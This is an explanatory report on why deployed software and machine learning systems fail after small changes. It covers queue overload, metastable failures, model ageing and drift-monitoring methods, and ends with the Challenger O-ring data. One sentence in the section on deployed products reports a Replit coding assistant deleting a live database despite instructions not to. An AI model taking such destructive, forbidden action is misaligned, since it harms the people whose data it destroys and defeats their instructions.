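The numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes a single server with random arrival and service times. Increasing arrivals by only 4%, from 95 to 99 an hour, makes the average time five times as long, because the spare capacity for clearing a backlog falls from five requests an hour to one. Above 100 arrivals an hour, there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing. At 110, it grows by 10 requests every hour, so after five hours a new request waits about half an hour. Waymo's remote staff faced this kind of backlog during the San Francisco power cut.

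*Vesta* (2026) applies the same model to the servers that run language models. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) shows how small the difference can be between a program that keeps up with requests and one that falls behind. Two programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, each received 1.68 requests a second. SGLang completed 1.66 a second and kept up, while vLLM completed 1.58, or 4.4% fewer, and its backlog grew for as long as requests kept coming.

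By the paper's formula, a shortfall of that size adds about 14 seconds to a typical request's wait in a ten-minute test and about 14 minutes in a ten-hour test. A short test could therefore make an overloaded service look only slightly slow.

### Faults hidden by another part

A component can be faulty for years while another part of the system prevents the consequences. Suppose a fault affects one request in 100, and a separate check catches 99% of the errors. Users then see one error in 10,000 requests. If an engineer removes the check because it seems unnecessary, users see 100 times as many errors, although the faulty component hasn't changed.

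A small change can do a lot of damage if it removes something that was hiding or limiting another fault. At Anthropic, engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding a second fault in how Claude selected words. The protection can also be unintentional. The g-force condition in the first version of MCAS also limited the harm a false sensor reading could do, and Boeing removed it for another reason.

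If one part of a system keeps a fault in another from causing a failure, tests of the whole system can't reveal the fault. Engineers can check for it by switching off the protective part in a test, but only if they know that part is protecting something.

### Feedback from users and markets

With feedback, a system's output changes what it receives next. Suppose 100 extra searches for flu lead a search engine to make suggestions that produce another 50 searches, which then produce 25, and so on. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 200. If each round were 90% as large as the one before, the total would be 1,000. At 100% or more, the total would keep growing until something else stopped it, so, as with the queue, a modest change near this limit has a very large effect.

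The mechanism can also occur in systems without a learned model. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends the request again, up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then lowered it again. The server did not recover, and its queue was still full 600 seconds later.

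When the queue reaches about 90 requests, a new one waits 9 seconds, so clients begin to resend theirs. One request can become four, so the load can rise from 9.5 requests a second to as many as 38. Without the repeats, a queue of 100 would clear in about 200 seconds at the normal load. Engineers call this self-sustaining overload a metastable failure, because it continues after its trigger has gone. Such failures also happen outside simulations. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 of them at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud service.

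Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, produced a similar failure on real language model servers, using artificial requests and fairly small models. Their simulated users were AI agents, whose conversations go back and forth many times. At each turn, a server processes only about 550 new tokens if it still has the earlier conversation in its temporary store, but about 11,100 if it doesn't. A burst of new conversations pushes older ones out of the store. This makes every turn slower, so even more conversations have been pushed out by the time they continue.

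In all 30 runs, the servers stayed in this state after a burst of 200 conversations until the run ended more than two hours later. The same load without the burst had caused no trouble. In a smaller series on one setup, bursts of 25 or 40 never trapped the server, 50 trapped it in one run out of three, and 60 trapped it every time. An operator who had seen the server handle a burst of 40 would have had no reason to expect a failure at 60. Limiting the number of conversations in progress prevented the failure in every run where it was used.

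People's responses to a model can also change the data it receives. Zillow's high offers attracted the sellers most likely to cost it money. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) gives a less obvious example, in which engineers service machines according to a model's predictions. If the servicing works, the machines have fewer of the breakdowns the model was trained to predict. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) shows that when people adapt to a classifier's decisions, the model that was best before they adapted can be worse than the best one afterwards by up to twice the total variation distance between the old and new data.

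### Is this a flaw of learned models?

A common view is that brittleness comes from machine learning, because models learn accidental patterns where people would understand the task. The Aberdeen mammography study supports this view, because the software upgrade that disrupted the AI made no noticeable difference to the radiologists. The cow example also supports it, since a person who knows what a cow is can recognise one on a beach.

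But the recorded cases don't show that hand-written software is much safer from small changes, as it should be if learning were the main cause. The Patriot, Ariane 5 and MCAS contained no learned models, and neither did the server that got stuck on repeated requests. Of the five mechanisms, only shortcuts and underspecification depend on learning from examples, and even these are not unique to machines. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtly different colours, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint. Students who memorise a textbook can do well in a multiple-choice exam but fail when the questions require understanding.

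The rival view is that any system with tightly connected parts is brittle. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a careful version of this argument, tracing metastable failures to parts that would each recover on their own but disturb one another when combined. For example, it is sensible for a client to resend a request that may have been lost, and for a server to work through its queue, but together these behaviors can keep the system overloaded. The fault is present from the day someone connects the two, but has no effect until there is a large enough shock.

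Connections can't be the whole explanation either. The 50 image classifiers had the same design and no other system to interact with, yet they differed widely on pixelated images. Connected parts also don't have to fail. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that, with the same parts and connections, the overload disappears if the server handles original requests before repeated ones, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt.

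The two views apply to different stages of a failure. On Ariane 5, the first error, a failed number conversion, did not require a complicated interaction, but it destroyed the rocket only because of how other parts responded to it. Looser connections between the parts would have contained the damage, but the conversion would still have failed.

Learning does make a system's limits harder to identify. Ariane's engineers could have worked out their software's limits from the code. Nobody has a list of acceptable machine settings for a network that reads mammograms, so developers usually have to discover its limits by testing it under conditions they expect to matter.

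## How common are these failures?

To calculate a failure rate from a collection of disasters, we also need to know how many changes did no harm. Suppose two companies each report ten serious failures after minor changes. If the first made 1,000 such changes and the second made a million, their failure rates are 1% and 0.001%. Accident reports describe the failures but rarely give the total number of changes, because few people investigate a change that did no harm. The collection therefore suffers from selection bias, because whether a case is included depends on how it turned out.

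In hindsight, a harmless change can also look like a cause. If a team updates its software every day, every failure happens within a day of an update, including those the update did not cause. Investigators who look for a small change before an accident will nearly always find one. The evidence is much stronger when engineers can reproduce the failure, as they did using Ariane 5's flight path.

Collections also miss failures that nobody notices. A machine learning system can stay online and return valid-looking answers while its predictions get worse (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*). A collection of known cases could therefore make these failures seem more or less common than they are. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the systems before they know which ones will fail.

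### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues did this with 32 datasets. These covered temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. The researchers trained four standard kinds of model on each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

They simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the previous year's data and tested it on data from a random later time. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a result of 2 meant the mean squared error had doubled.

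Models got worse with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. Some declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Some kept a low median error but became less predictable, so an operator who watched only the median would miss the change. In others, the error rose and fell with the seasons. The outcome depended on the model as well as the data. On the same weather records, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for one year and then deteriorated.

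The 91% includes every model that got worse, even if it was still useful. Nobody retrained the models as they aged, so the figure is not a failure rate for deployed systems. The datasets also had little variety, since 26 of the 32 concerned flight delays or share prices. But the researchers had excluded data with sudden jumps, so many models got worse without any change in the data that would have alarmed an operator.

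Newer studies also find that models lose accuracy as they age, some much faster than others. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many model designs on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and summaries of scientific papers. The designs that were most accurate on data from their own period declined fastest, because they relied on distinctive details that often change over time. Models built on large pretrained networks were less accurate at first but declined more slowly. The model with the best test score may therefore need replacing sooner.

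Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, trained a language model on news up to January 2012 and did not update it. On later news, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 30% higher than that of a model updated every month. They also tried to calculate a future version of a model from its past versions, but no method consistently did better than using the latest version.

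Results from hospitals vary widely. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that the performance of a clinical model trained on a single year's data fell by 11.5% within two years at Duke, one of two US health systems studied. In Hong Kong, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found that a model trained on patients from 2008 still had an AUC of 0.85 for predicting deaths in 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on patients from 2017. AUC doesn't show whether the older model would have needed a new alarm threshold.

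### Rebuilding a famous test

Accuracy can also fall when researchers simply collect the test data again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images long used as standard tests of image recognition. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and took images from the same sources. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

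The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and one that scored 70% would score about 58%. The newest and most accurate models lost slightly less than the others. They should have lost the most if the drop had come from years of tuning models to the old images.

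Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in how the old and new images had been matched, which relied on the share of people who agreed with each image's label. With only a few judges per image, some ambiguous images get high agreement by chance, so the new set was harder than it seemed. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

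Those image models are now obsolete, but researchers have found a similar pattern in language models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model reword each question in six common tests five times, then gave the reworded questions to 34 models. Most models scored lower on the reworded questions. On average, a model's answer varied with the wording for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the test.

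Again, the rankings largely held. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was above 0.9 on all six tests, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept the same order. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, found less agreement. When its developers changed the instructions for a summarising task, tau averaged 0.683, so about 84% of pairs kept their order. Models with similar scores often swapped places, but the best group stayed ahead of the worst. A test score is therefore more useful for choosing between two models with very different scores than for predicting how often the chosen one will be wrong.

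### Right once or right every time

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

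The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure, in which a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, giving 16 correct answers in total.

The two figures differ because the first counts correct answers and the second counts families without any errors. Suppose a model makes 1,600 attempts across 100 families and gets 97% right. It makes 48 errors, and the stricter score depends on how many families contain them.

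| Where the 48 errors fall | Correct answers | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| All in 3 families | 97% | 97% |
| 3 or 4 in each of 14 families | 97% | 86% |
| 1 in each of 48 families | 97% | 52% |

The real results resemble the middle row. The best five models also scored 100% when they needed only one success in four attempts at each question, so they could answer every question, but not on every attempt. The first figure is more relevant to a person who asks once and checks the answer, and the second to a company that runs the same task thousands of times without supervision.

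Both figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes the test good at finding weaknesses but, like a collection of disasters, a poor guide to how common failures are. The stricter score also combines repeated attempts with changes to the question, so it doesn't show how much the changes alone hurt performance.

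Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, although Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that only 316 of the 544 questions (58%) included an image. Giving the models more time to reason reduced these errors much less than errors on text.

### Have larger models solved the problem?

Older models were sensitive to wording, but the tests made them look more sensitive than they were. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which changes to formatting alone, such as spacing and capital letters, moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions and traced much of the variation to scoring, since a program that looks for one exact answer may reject a correct synonym. They concluded that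 modern models are more robust than people had believed.

Larger models also seem less prone to these failures. Among the models with more than 15 billion parameters in the study by Lunardi and colleagues, the more accurate ones also gave more consistent answers. The website for SimpleBench, a test of trick questions, used to state that ordinary people outperformed every model, but its developers have now crossed out that claim.

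Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues are less optimistic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

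Most models coped well with broken tools and new formats. Many still struggled with reworded instructions, though the latest models did somewhat better. The models also often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on the next, which average accuracy doesn't show. For example, one agent might complete the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every run, while another completes each task four times out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but users can learn to predict only the first agent's failures.

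These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, who scored answers to test questions rather than long tasks. In a long task, small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 98% of the time.

The optimistic view therefore seems partly right, since the best current models are much less likely to fail because somebody rewords a simple question. But a high robustness score covers only the changes the testers included, and Rabanser and colleagues say their tests represent only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Tests of a model alone also miss faults in the rest of the product, such as Anthropic's caching bug. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents can get worse over many sessions as their stored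 memories change, even if the model stays the same.

### Rates in deployed products

Companies sometimes publish how many requests a known fault affected, as Anthropic did for its routing error. These figures measure the size of one failure but don't show how many of a company's updates cause failures.

The outside tests of Epic's sepsis model come closer to giving a failure rate, because they include hospitals where it worked fairly well. But hospitals that test a product and publish the results may not be typical of its users. It is also unclear how many failures companies catch. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that presented a way to monitor machine learning systems in production. Forty-five gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method offline or in a controlled setting, and nine tested it in live use.

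Incident reports, like the disasters at the start of this section, don't show how often such failures happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how often the assistant had access to a live database and did not delete it.

A more useful record would list every change, including harmless ones, how much people used the system before and after each one, and the faults that staff caught in time. It would also state how staff checked for harm, since a shift in the data can set off an alarm without making the system perform worse.

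Rare failures would still be hard to measure. Suppose a company records 1,000 minor changes in a year and two of them cause serious failures. The best estimate is a rate of 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. If the company kept making 1,000 changes a year, it could expect anything from one serious failure every four years to seven a year.

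## Which signals give warning before the outcomes are known?

Often nobody can check a prediction until long after people have acted on it. A bank that estimates a customer's chance of default over the next 12 months must wait that long to count the defaults. It may learn of card fraud only when a customer disputes a payment. Some outcomes never become known. If the bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

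Before the outcomes are known, operators can monitor the inputs, the system's answers, an estimate of its accuracy, or a small sample of cases that people check. The later items are better evidence of harm, but they usually take more work.

### Did the data arrive intact?

The easiest checks look for missing fields, old data and values in the wrong format. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will not renew. One of the model's inputs is how much each person has listened recently. If a program fails to match some subscribers with their listening records (a "failed join"), it may fill in zero, and the service suddenly seems to have many inactive users.

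A real fall in listening would give the model the same inputs as a failed join, but it calls for a different response. A failed join needs repair, whereas a real change in behaviour may mean that the model needs retraining. Engineers can distinguish the two using ordinary records: a flag that shows whether each join succeeded, a time stamp that shows how old the listening figures are, and a version number that shows which program calculated them.

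These checks can run before the model makes a prediction, but they only find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for. The size of a fault is also a poor guide to the damage it does. A failed join that empties a whole group of columns may do far less harm than a short delay in one important input.

### Measuring input drift

Data can arrive intact and still describe different people. Banks commonly measure this with the population stability index, which compares the share of customers in each of several bins when the model was built with the share now:

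index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose a bank sorts its customers into three risk groups.

| Group | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. By the usual rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial one, so this shift would not trigger an alert. But if 2%, 5% and 15% of the customers in the three groups default, the overall default rate rises from 5.5% to 6.8%, which is nearly a quarter more bad loans.

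Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. Even if nothing had changed, an index this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time with 100 customers, but practically never with 10,000.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes sample size into account. It adds up the shares from the lowest value to the highest, separately for the old and new data, and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. In the example, the totals are 50%, 80% and 100% for the old data and 40%, 70% and 100% for the new, so the largest gap is 10 percentage points. It then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

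With a lot of data, this test has the opposite problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large only 0.15% of the time. The test therefore counts this as a real change, but hardly any bank would care.

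Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a more intuitive measure, the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the three risk groups it is 40% + 30% + 20%, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the total variation distance defined earlier. If the customers within each group are the same as before, the model's share of wrong answers can't have risen by more than 10 percentage points.

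### Testing many inputs at once

A model with 48 inputs, like Clalit's, needs 48 such tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff can expect two or three false alarms each time they run the set. *Failing Loudly* (2018) uses a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each input then raises an alarm only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than about 0.1% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm across the set to 5% at most, but makes a moderate change in a single input easier to miss.

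Testing each input separately also misses changes in how inputs are combined. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old and half take a certain drug. Last year only the old patients took it, and this year only the young ones do. Both shares are still 50%, so a test of each input finds no change, even though no patient this year has a combination of age and drug use that was seen last year.

One test for such a change trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones. An AUC close to 0.5 on cases it has not seen means the model can't tell them apart, while a clearly higher AUC means something has changed. Other tests calculate a distance between the two sets of data across all inputs. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) shuffles the old and new cases together 100 times and recalculates the distance each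 time.

A joint test produces one alarm instead of 48, but the alarm doesn't show which input to investigate. The test also needs enough cases to be reliable. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Most detectors found the shift more reliably in groups of 64 images than in groups of 16. Methods that scored one image at a time were fast but weak, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77.

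### Two shifted hospitals, one failure

A drift alarm goes off when a system's inputs or outputs change statistically, whether or not its accuracy changes. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) shows how much these statistical changes can differ from changes in accuracy, using a model that classifies small pieces of microscope images as tumour or normal tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner provided the baseline, and two others each used a different scanner.

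On two standard measures, the images from both new hospitals differed from the baseline by about 25 times the normal variation within it. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. On a third measure, the difference was about 130 times the normal variation at the hospital where the model failed and about 270 times at the one where it did well. These measures include every difference in colour or sharpness, even those that don't affect the model's answers.

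The model's outputs were more informative. At the hospital where it failed, many of its tumour probabilities had moved towards 50%. Guan and Zhou measured this with an index equal to twice the average distance of the probabilities from 50%. The index is 0 if every probability is 50% and 1 if every probability is either 0% or 100%. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch from that hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 in every batch from the other hospital.

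This is promising, but the evidence comes from only two new hospitals, since 20 batches from one hospital are not 20 independent tests. The researchers also set the share of images showing tumours at half in every batch. In ordinary use that share varies, which could change the index simply because the model is more confident about normal tissue than about tumours.

### Signals from the system's own answers

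Operators can apply the same drift tests to a model's outputs. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the probabilities a network produces. Output tests don't respond to input changes that the model ignores. Even a simple count of answers can help. In Aberdeen, a daily chart of how many women Mia would have recalled from each machine would have shown the effect of the software upgrade almost at once.

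A change in a model's answers may be correct, since sepsis alerts can increase because more patients have sepsis. An unchanged average can also be misleading. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that one change among a bank's customers may raise the average predicted risk while another lowers it by the same amount.

Some tools also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model gives its three latest answers a 90%, 80% and 60% chance of being right, its estimated accuracy is the average, 77%. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, note that this works only if there are enough cases and the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Concept shift can ruin the calibration without changing the model's confidence. A fraud detector that processed the same kinds of purchase in April 2020 as before would have reported the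 same confidence, even though the chance that those purchases were fraudulent had changed.

Another signal is how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Zafar and colleagues found that these contributions can stay much the same while the predictions get worse. In one of their tests, on data about criminal reoffending, a detector that examined one input at a time also missed a slight change in age, even though the model's false positives had increased.

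### Measuring the error directly

In a few systems, part of the right answer is available immediately. Buildings and movement distort the signal between a phone and a base station, and the station has to estimate this distortion to decode the signal. The station never has access to the true distortion, but phones regularly send known signals, called pilots, and the station can compare what it receives with what was sent.

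In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) used the pilots to check a model that estimates the distortion. They hid six of the 24 groups of pilots from the model, had it predict them from the other 18, and compared its predictions with what the station had received. They then subtracted the mismatch that random noise would cause, which left an estimate of the model's error.

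The researchers compared this monitor with drift detectors in simulations. They set all of them to give false alarms 5% of the time under one type of radio conditions, then changed the conditions. They counted a time window as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times its normal level, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times. The input drift detector flagged 43% of windows under one harmless set of conditions, but only 13% under a set where the model had become much worse. The table gives the results for all conditions.

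| Monitor | Harmful windows flagged | Harmless windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the inputs | 38% | 31% |
| Drift in activity inside the model | 58% | 34% |
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |

An input drift alarm multiplied the odds that a window was harmful by 1.2 (38 ÷ 31), so it was almost no use as a warning, while an alarm from the error monitor multiplied them by about 9. When the researchers averaged the signals over five windows, the error monitor improved, flagging 96% of harmful windows and 8% of harmless ones. The input drift alarm, however, flagged 53% of the harmless windows, because more data made it easier to detect differences that didn't matter, as with the bank's 100,000 customers.

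Even a good measure of error may not capture the harm users notice. Darabi and colleagues had their monitor switch, window by window, between the model and a conventional method. In a test with repeated changes of conditions, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed to decode, compared with 16% to 17% when the station always used the conventional method. The model's errors were smaller on average, but more of them were the kind that disrupts decoding at the receiver. When the researchers measured that kind of error specifically, 19% to 20% of blocks failed, still slightly more than with the conventional method alone.

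### A few human checks and many machine ones

Most systems have nothing like a pilot signal, so someone has to check a sample of the answers. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but a small sample makes it imprecise. If people check 100 answers and find 10 wrong, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point takes about 3,500 checks.

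Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of each human check by adding labels from a second model. The method works like this:

1. Before release, estimate the system's normal error rate and add a margin for chance.
2. After release, regularly take a small batch of cases. A person labels a few of them (one per batch in the experiments), and the second model labels those and many more (another 15).
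3. Calculate the system's error rate on the cases without human labels, as if the second model were always right.
4. On the cases with human labels, calculate how far the second model's labels understate or overstate the error rate, and correct the estimate by that amount.
5. Average the corrected estimates from all batches so far and subtract a margin for chance. If the result is still above the normal rate from step 1 plus a tolerated increase, raise an alarm.

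Suppose that after 100 batches, the second model labels 12% of the 1,500 cases without human labels as errors. On the 100 cases with human labels, people label 18 as errors and the second model labels 13. Adding this 5-point difference to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 17%. If the human and model labels disagree on seven of those 100 cases, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 points for the human checks alone.

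The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor model makes the estimate less precise. The margin in step 5 is wide enough that staff can check the result after every batch. As long as the true average stays within the tolerated limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, usually 25% in the experiments.

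This guarantee requires no assumptions about the second model or about how the data change. But staff must check a random sample of the cases the system handles. If they check only answers that look odd, the correction will be wrong. They must also be able to tell the right answer soon. People usually can for a photograph or a chatbot's answer, but no expert can say today whether a particular loan will default next year.

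| | Noisy images | Language model questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passed the tolerated limit | batch 600 | batch 280 |
| Alarm with human and machine labels | about 760 | about 500 |
| Alarm with human labels only | about 800 | about 530 |

The second model shortened the delay by about 20% on images and 12% on questions. A monitor without human labels raised no alarm during the image test. A stronger second model helped. With GPT-4.1 and an adjustable weight on its labels, the alarm for the language model came at about batch 450.

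Most of the delay remained, partly because the method averages over the whole period since release. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, the limit is 15%, and the rate jumps to 30%. If the jump comes after 200 batches at the normal rate, the average takes 67 more batches to pass the limit, and if it comes after 1,000, the average takes 334. The longer a system has worked well, the slower the alarm, which is a serious drawback for systems that fail after years of good service. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect lasting deterioration, and other methods test the current error rate instead.

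### Recreating today's conditions in old data

For outcomes that take months, Leest and colleagues propose using old cases whose outcomes are already known. Their method, counterfactual model testing, estimates how the model would have done on those cases under today's conditions. For the music service, it has five steps:

1. Choose an earlier group of subscribers for whom the service knows who renewed.
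2. Use the records of the data system to find out what has gone wrong since, for example that age is now missing for 60% of subscribers.
3. Cause the same fault in the old data by deleting ages at the same rate and filling the gaps as the live system does.
4. Give more weight to the old subscribers who resemble today's, comparing them only on data that the fault has not affected.
5. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with what happened.

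Engineers can then repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much that repair would help.

The researchers tested the method on real data into which they had introduced faults. The table shows how many percentage points the accuracy estimates were from the true accuracy when the fault was missing data.

| What the estimate took into account | Twelve public datasets | Music subscribers |
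|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes the old accuracy) | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| The fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| The change in people only | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 |

In a 12-week trial on the music data, where outcomes took 37 days to arrive, the researchers introduced five faults. The tests were useful for deciding what to repair. In week 6, a failed join affected many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a wrong list of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, updating stale listening figures would have lowered the model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of departing subscribers found.

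However, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving was nearly double that of the week before. The introduced faults had not caused the fall. The method assumes that people with similar unaffected data still behave as such people did in the old data, and that the old data include enough people like today's. It also assumes that engineers have identified the faults, and its errors grew when some were missed. It is therefore more useful for measuring the effect of a known problem than for finding an unknown one.

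### Predicting a drop before release

Developers can also simulate a change before it happens. They often test image classifiers by making pictures brighter or blurrier, but a new scanner alters images in more complicated ways. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to redraw a patient's X-ray as if another scanner had taken it, while keeping the anatomy largely the same. The researchers ran pneumonia classifiers on the redrawn images and compared the change in performance with the change on real images from the other scanner.

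The predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations. But Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, was only 0.49, so about a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order. The correlation is probably so high because the results cover two changes of scanner, one that made the classifiers worse and one that made them better. A test that predicted only the direction of each change would also have had a high correlation. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the method can choose the best of several classifiers for a particular new scanner.

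For mammography classifiers that estimated breast density, the correlation was 0.69. Estimates from the redrawn images had the right direction of change in 96% of cases but understated the losses, especially for one scanner.

The program needs training images from the new scanner, but not diagnoses for them. A hospital could use it during the weeks between installing a machine and confirming the first diagnoses, or earlier if another hospital already has the same model. It can't predict the effect of a machine or software version until someone has collected images from it.

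## How should alarms and releases be arranged so that warnings are acted on?

A warning can prevent a failure only if somebody acts on it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's Space Shuttle, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning because of the cold. Their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

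### Challenger and the missing flights

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition the pressure bent the joints open, and the rings had to move into the gap fast enough to keep the hot gas in. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol's tests showed that the second ring, the backup, would seal during the first 170 milliseconds but had only a slight chance of sealing after 330 milliseconds. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, so the first ring might fail too late for the second to seal.

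Forecasts for the launch ranged from 26°F to 31°F. The rings had been at about 53°F on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, when gas got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol's engineers therefore recommended not launching below 53°F. A NASA manager said he was "appalled", and Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk among themselves. According to the Presidential Commission, a senior Thiokol manager asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat". The company then approved the launch.

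During the call, somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. The managers compared only the seven flights with ring damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F without a clear trend. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 statistical paper, which explains that the undamaged flights were missing because people thought they contained no information about temperature. With them included, the pattern is plain:

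| Temperature of the rings | Flights | Flights with ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If damage had occurred at random on seven of the 24 flights, the chance that these would include all four of the coldest flights would be about 1 in 300. The evidence is a little weaker than that because the people who chose the temperature cutoff had already seen the data.

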